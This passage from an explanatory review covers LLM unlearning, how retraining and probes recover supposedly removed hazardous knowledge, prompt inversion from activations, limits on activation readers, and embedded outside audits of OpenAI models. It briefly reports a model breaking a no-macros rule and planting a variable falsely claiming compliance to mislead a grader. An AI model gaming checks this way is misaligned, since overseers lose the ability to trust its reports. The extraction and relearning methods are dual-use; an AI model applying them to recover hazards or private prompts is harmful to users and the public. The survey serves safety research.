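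The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before unlearning them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. Accuracy must then have been below 35% too, hardly better than the 31% reached by a model that had never seen the birthdays. Those two methods may have removed the facts. If so, steering may have failed on the invented authors for the same reason. Facts added late seem easier to remove than facts from the original training data, which matters to researchers who plant secrets in models.

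Retraining on unrelated data can also undo unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities.

Six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, each made with a different method, show a similar pattern. Training on school mathematics problems raised the RMU version's score on the WMDP biology questions from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%. The same training raised the NPO version's score from 27% to 49% and the gradient difference version's from 26% to 54%. However, the gradient difference version's general knowledge score increased by about as much, so it may only have recovered from damage. Only one version's refusals could be switched off cleanly, and doing so recovered no knowledge, which suggests that the model was not just refusing to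 share what it knew.

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate these recoveries. Removing a direction tied to the unlearned subject restored 57% of the accuracy that the RMU version had lost. But in a small sample of the newly correct answers, only 40% came with supporting reasoning, compared with 63% of the answers that were right all along.

The format of the retraining data may also matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of unlearning failures. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so some facts may have returned because the questions looked alike. Deeb and Roger's conclusion would still stand, because a model can't learn the year of an event from the format of a question.

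### What a failed test can show

If a readout recovers a fact after unlearning, the fact was not removed, provided that the answer didn't come from a guess or from information in the readout itself. A failed readout is only weak evidence of removal. Suppose a fact has a 50% chance of remaining, and the readout recovers 40% of the facts that remain. A success raises the chance to 100%, but a failure lowers it only to 37.5%, which is (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5).

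Further failures to recover information may be weaker evidence of removal than they seem, because different tests can fail for the same reason. Probes and rephrased questions both failed to recover information from models unlearned with RMU, and both depend on the activations that RMU disrupts.

Retraining is more sensitive, but it also has limits. Deeb and Roger tested it on a model they had trained to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. However, they warn that retraining might miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model, because restoring one fact would then not restore the others.

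RMU is therefore a partial exception to the view that readouts recover suppressed information. The information is still in the model, and someone with the weights can recover it by retraining. But the known probes do not detect it in the activations, so someone who can only read activations may get nothing.

### More durable unlearning

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo. The researchers divided activations on hazardous biology text into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The largest components mostly carried general content, such as common words and broad terms like "virus", while the smaller ones carried more specific content.

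They then looked at where training changes the weights. Of the changes that older unlearning methods made to the analysed components, 33–41% were in the largest 50. For a simulated attacker who retrained the model, the figure was 34%. The older methods were therefore changing the weights where retraining most easily reverses changes, and also damaging the model's general abilities.

RepSelect weakens the largest components of each update before applying it. If λ(i) is the size of component i and λ(min) is the size of the smallest component it adjusts, it multiplies component i by

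λ(min) / λ(i)

The smallest component stays the same, while one ten times as large is cut to a tenth of its size. Only about 6% of the changes then fall in the largest 50 components.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, then retrained the models on material similar to what the methods had targeted. After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was still 4 to 40 times larger than the best older method's. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability per token of the biology answers rose from 1.7% after unlearning to 3.3% after retraining. General knowledge scores stayed within 1–2% of the original.

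The large ratios are partly due to the strict limit on side effects, under which some older methods had almost no effect. In absolute terms, RepSelect did much worse on harmful tendencies than on facts. After retraining, the per-token probability of responses that encourage cruelty to animals was only about 13% below the original. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions multiply across tokens, so a 50-token answer would keep about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that is the probability of one exact wording, and the model could say the same thing in other words.

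The biology retraining was also small, with 282 short texts repeated ten times. RepSelect is the best evidence so far that unlearning in a finished model can last, but researchers have not yet tested it with as much retraining as they have used on filtered models.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also emphasises the minor components of a model's representations to make unlearning more durable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a different approach, based on the observation that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights can reverse the unlearning. Training can instead move the model towards a flatter region by minimising the loss under the worst small change an attacker could make.

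### Distilling into a fresh model

The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues also points to a remedy. They trained a randomly initialized model to copy the outputs of the English-only model. The new model later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, even though it had behaved almost identically to the formerly bilingual model, which relearned Korean quickly.

Distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher model's outputs, can make unlearning harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had been unlearned with three methods, including RMU and gradient difference. In every case, the student relearned the suppressed subject much more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. This is probably because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire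 information that the teacher retains but doesn't express.

Information that leaks into the teacher's outputs can still pass to the student. This may be why distillation worked less well after RMU in the arithmetic experiment. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher.

Distillation into a fresh model takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it, instead of starting again. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

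(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. They then trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. A higher α made the result more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

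Those results come from very small models. On Gemma 2 2B, with the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, since it used only a tiny fraction of the amount of text in Gemma's original training.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep the information out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of key terms to flag documents, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for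 training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

This test measures something different from Deeb and Roger's, because so much text on a subject can teach a model facts it never had. The result mainly shows that teaching a filtered model takes a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Their other experiment is more informative about hidden knowledge. Training on unrelated text did not improve the filtered models' scores on the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts activations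 much as RMU does.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and were ten times more resistant to retraining than models treated with a leading unlearning method.

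Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know about a subject to refuse questions on it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model.

A filter has to catch a subject wherever it appears in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Filtering also can't repair an existing model, so a developer who identifies a danger after training has to retrain from scratch. It may not prevent unwanted tendencies either. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic text removed did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because toxicity depends less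 on precise facts.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models biology questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with a passage in the prompt. A model that can search the web could therefore regain much of what a filter removed, as long as the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that host their own models could benefit from this by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

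## Whether a readout can be limited to the information wanted

If a model still holds sensitive information, its developer can try to limit what a readout discloses. An auditor might need to know whether a reply is deceptive, but not what illness the user has or how a dangerous procedure works. How hard it is to limit a readout this way depends partly on how much information it can disclose.

### Bits and tokens

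One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A linear probe with a fixed threshold has only two possible outputs, so it discloses at most one bit per use. Errors reduce this. If the answers are equally likely and the probe is wrong 10% of the time either way, its output carries

1 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits

A readout that returns words can disclose much more, because each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits.

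| Readout | Output for one activation | Most it can disclose | Who chooses the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a threshold | Yes or no | 1 bit | Whoever labelled the training data |
| Activation oracle, yes-or-no question | Yes or no | 1 bit | Whoever asks |
| Logit lens | Top five tokens in order | 83 bits | Nobody |
| Activation oracle, open question | 20 tokens | 332 bits | Whoever asks |
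| Natural language autoencoder | 500 tokens | 8,300 bits | Nobody |

The real figures for text are much lower, because ordinary language is predictable and some of the claims are confabulated. But even at two bits per token, 500 tokens would carry a thousand times as much information as the probe's output.

The number of bits a probe discloses does not measure harm. If 1% of users have an illness, a perfect probe for it discloses only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. But for a user who has the illness, the positive result carries 6.6 bits and may be the most sensitive fact in the conversation. Small disclosures also add up. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one person among eight billion, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A probe protects users mainly because its subject is fixed in advance, so running it on every token of a conversation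 gives thousands of outputs about the same property.

### What activations disclose about users

A natural language autoencoder's explanations aren't limited to a chosen subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the context. The explanations also sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. An explanation of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a much longer text, but explanations of many different tokens could together cover much of it. Some quotations are invented, though, and someone without the original text would have trouble telling which.

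People who hold the model's weights can recover the input more reliably. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that, under mild conditions, two different inputs never produce the same sequence of last-layer activations in a standard model. The activations therefore determine the text. Because each activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, a program can recover the text one token at a time by searching for the token that would produce the observed activation.

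Słowikowski and Majewski tried to recover prompts from GPT-2's activations, using the first ten tokens of web pages as the prompts. They recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% with a larger search. Most of the errors were in common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly, which is the worse outcome for privacy. A wrong token also produces a clear mismatch with the observed activations, so an attacker can tell without seeing the original prompt whether the recovery worked. An earlier method recovered all 100 prompts in a comparison, taking less than a second per token.

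GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and ten tokens is a short prompt. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering sensitive prompts as long as 4,112 tokens, from material that included medical dialogues and requests for coding help. Some of its methods need white-box access to the model and others only black-box access, but all start from the activations. When the researchers added noise to the activations as a defence, they could still recover text with a similar meaning, even with enough noise to make the model's output much worse.

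These results matter most where someone can get the activations but not the text. For example, a phone may run a model's first layers and send the activations to a server, or a company may store activations computed from confidential documents. Both arrangements protect the text only if nobody can reconstruct it from the activations.

Withholding the activations doesn't fully protect a prompt either. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and Finlayson (2025) recovered hidden prompts from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, which some providers return with each reply. Their method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

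Inferring a user's traits takes less detail than recovering a prompt. Bazzani and Mossing inferred bloggers' ages and essay writers' native languages from only four to eight activations, using a trained verbalizer. A person who has never stated their age or first language may not expect anyone to find it in a model's activations.

### Narrow questions

An auditor can limit what an activation oracle discloses by asking only the question they need answered, such as whether the model believed its own answer. If the software accepts only "yes" or "no" as a reply, each reply carries at most one bit. This protects users when the auditor is careful, but someone else can ask the same oracle about a user's health.

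The oracle can also respond to open-ended requests. Denamganaï gave an oracle a single generic request and had a judge model use its answers to pick the true account of a conversation from several close alternatives. The judge did only somewhat worse with these answers than with a natural language autoencoder's explanations of the same activations. The answers and explanations shared only a minority of their concepts, so blocking what one method tends to disclose would not necessarily block what the other discloses.

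Restricting the question is not enough if the oracle can reply at length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles on millions of examples of reproducing the text before an activation. On one test, these oracles tried to reproduce that text instead of answering the question. If the text came from a private conversation, a user who asked a harmless question could receive part of it.

Narrow questions also make an auditor miss problems that nobody has thought of. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code stating that it had not. The natural language autoencoder's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. An auditor with a fixed list of questions would have found this only if one of them was about misleading graders.

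### Training the reader to decline

A developer could train the reader itself to leave out certain subjects, which would keep those subjects from people who can use the reader but not change it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* gives some idea of what other effects this training might have, although the omissions in that study were accidental. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the activations of those versions. They expected each oracle to specialize in its own model's word.

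The opposite happened. On models trained only to give hints about their secret word, an oracle built from the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it.

An oracle trained to decline on purpose might have the same two weaknesses. Anyone with its weights could fit a probe and get the information, while an auditor who could only ask questions would see no sign that anything was missing. The auditor might take the oracle's silence as evidence that the model was safe. Training the oracle to refuse openly would be better for the auditor, but an open refusal reveals that the forbidden subject is present.

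Natural language autoencoders add a difficulty because their training rewards any statement that helps rebuild the activation. If a penalty stopped the verbalizer from stating a user's gender, the verbalizer could still earn most of the reward by mentioning other details that let the reconstructor infer the gender. A person reading the explanation might also infer it from those details.

### Filtering the output

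Filtering leaves the reader unchanged and removes sensitive statements from its text before anyone sees them. Software that has the original conversation can easily find exact quotations. Inferences are harder to catch because the reader can word them in many ways. They also tend to recur from token to token, so the filter must catch the same inference many times. Suppose 50 explanations each mention a user's occupation, and the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each mention. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

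Filtering helps audits because it preserves the full text, which the developer can show to an investigator with a good reason to see it. But an auditor who sees only the filtered text may miss important clues, because a statement about a user can also be evidence of a fault in the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to English prompts, the explanations that led researchers to the faulty training data were about the user's supposed first language, so a filter that removed guesses about users' backgrounds would have deleted them.

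A stricter filter reports a verdict instead of text. Anthropic's measure of whether a model recognises tests already works roughly like this. For each response, the verbalizer produces up to 25,000 tokens of explanation, and a judge model reduces them to a single yes-or-no mark. A developer could show its staff only the marks, which would limit disclosure to one bit per response. Someone still has to read a sample of the explanations to check the judge, and the method detects only what the judge is set up to detect.

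### Erasing a concept before reading

Linear concept erasure changes the activations before the reader receives them. It needs examples with and without the concept, such as conversations with women and with men. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups and d = μ₁ − μ₀ the difference between them. The simplest version removes the part of each activation that lies along d:

h′ = h − (d·h / d·d) · d

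Suppose the averages are (2, 1.5) for women and (−2, −1.5) for men, so that d is (4, 3) and d·d is 25. For an activation h = (3, 1), d·h is 15, so the method subtracts 0.6 times d and leaves (0.6, −0.8). The same method moves both averages to (0, 0).

Once the averages are equal, a linear probe's average score is the same for both groups, whatever weights it uses. A linear probe fitted by the usual methods then can't do better than giving everyone the same probability. This guarantee is stronger than a filter's because it doesn't depend on wording.

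The guarantee doesn't cover readers that combine numbers in non-linear ways. Suppose that after erasure one entry of the activation is always 0 for women, and is 2 for half of the men and −2 for the other half. The averages are both 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but a reader that checks whether the entry is far from 0 can identify everyone's gender. More flexible readouts did something similar in the small network that Samanta and colleagues studied. An activation verbalizer is a whole language model, so it might also infer a user's gender from what remains, such as a reference to being pregnant.

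How much erasing d hinders an auditor depends on the angle between d and the direction that represents the hazard. If the cosine of that angle is c, the hazard direction keeps √(1 − c²) of its length. It keeps 99.5% when c is 0.1, which is about the figure Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, but only 60% when c is 0.8. Developers could measure the angle before relying on the method, but only for hazards they already know about.

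Erasure suits simple traits better than hazardous instructions. Erasing a trait such as gender requires one set of labels, but a procedure consists of many facts, and nobody has a direction for each. Erasing the whole subject would remove more of the detail, but it would also make it harder for an auditor to notice that the model was considering a weapon. Erasure also restricts only people who receive the altered activations, because anyone who can run the model can read the originals.

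### Publishing readers for open models

That last problem affects every limit on a reader for an open model. Anthropic has released the code for training natural language autoencoders, along with trained ones for several open models and an interactive demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. People who download the code and autoencoders can ask the model any question, remove any filter and retrain the reader.

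The case for publication is that outsiders can check the developer's claims, and they have done so. The studies of confabulation by Dingeto and by Lek and colleagues both relied on released autoencoders. Without the release, most knowledge of these errors would have come from the company that built the tool.

The case against publishing a reader is that it makes extraction easier. People who download a trained autoencoder don't have to train one, and they may be able to use it on other versions of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between versions of a model that have been trained further, though they did not study this carefully. Such transfer would help an outside auditor examine a company's customised model, and would equally help someone looking for confidential material that the company had trained into it.

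Defenders of publication can reply that anyone with the weights already has other ways to recover suppressed information. An attacker can often extract short secrets by constraining the model's replies, or restore unlearned facts by retraining it. An attacker can also recover prompts by inversion, with the further advantage of being able to check the result.

This reply is persuasive for short facts and for prompts, but less so for information that is rarely found by questioning the model, such as the hidden aim in the auditing contest. Using a demonstration on a website also takes much less skill than the alternatives. But nobody has shown that a published reader yields detailed hazardous content that other methods can't get from the same weights, and independent checks have already corrected earlier beliefs about how reliable these readers are. For models that are already open, the case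 for publication looks stronger than the case against it. Developers who want to keep a subject out of reach would do better to filter the training data than to withhold the reader.

### When the developer keeps the weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can also keep its activations private, so users can't use a readout unless the developer offers one. The people who could misuse a readout are mainly the developer's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems.

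The developer usually has the text of the conversations already, but a readout of live traffic adds the model's inferences about users, including things they never typed. To compare tests with ordinary use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic use for training. That limits whose conversations the researchers read, but users who agreed to training may not have expected their conversations to be used for a readout.

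Natural language autoencoders are still too expensive for developers to run on all their traffic. But Anthropic is working to make the method cheaper, so developers who want to protect users' privacy can't rely on cost to limit its use for long.

Keeping everything inside the company prevents outsiders from checking its findings. Agreements with outside assessors partly solve this problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a closer arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

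Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the nonprofit's staff can see raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI receives the report before its release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

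Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, has similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Of the four organisations, only Goodfire has an announced focus on model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

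Redaction, unlike the technical methods, limits disclosure after the assessor has seen the full output. An assessor could read everything a verbalizer produces, follow an unexpected clue and then publish only the conclusion, although the public can't check whatever evidence OpenAI removes. A reader trained to decline would give the assessor less information, without any notice that something was missing.

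Limits on access, unlike redactions, can prevent the assessor from seeing relevant evidence, and they have caused most of the dispute. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By early December the parties disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports a complaint from Apollo's head of research that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If the complaint is right, Apollo could miss a hazard that arose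 in any other part of training, even if its readout disclosed everything in the activations it was allowed to see.
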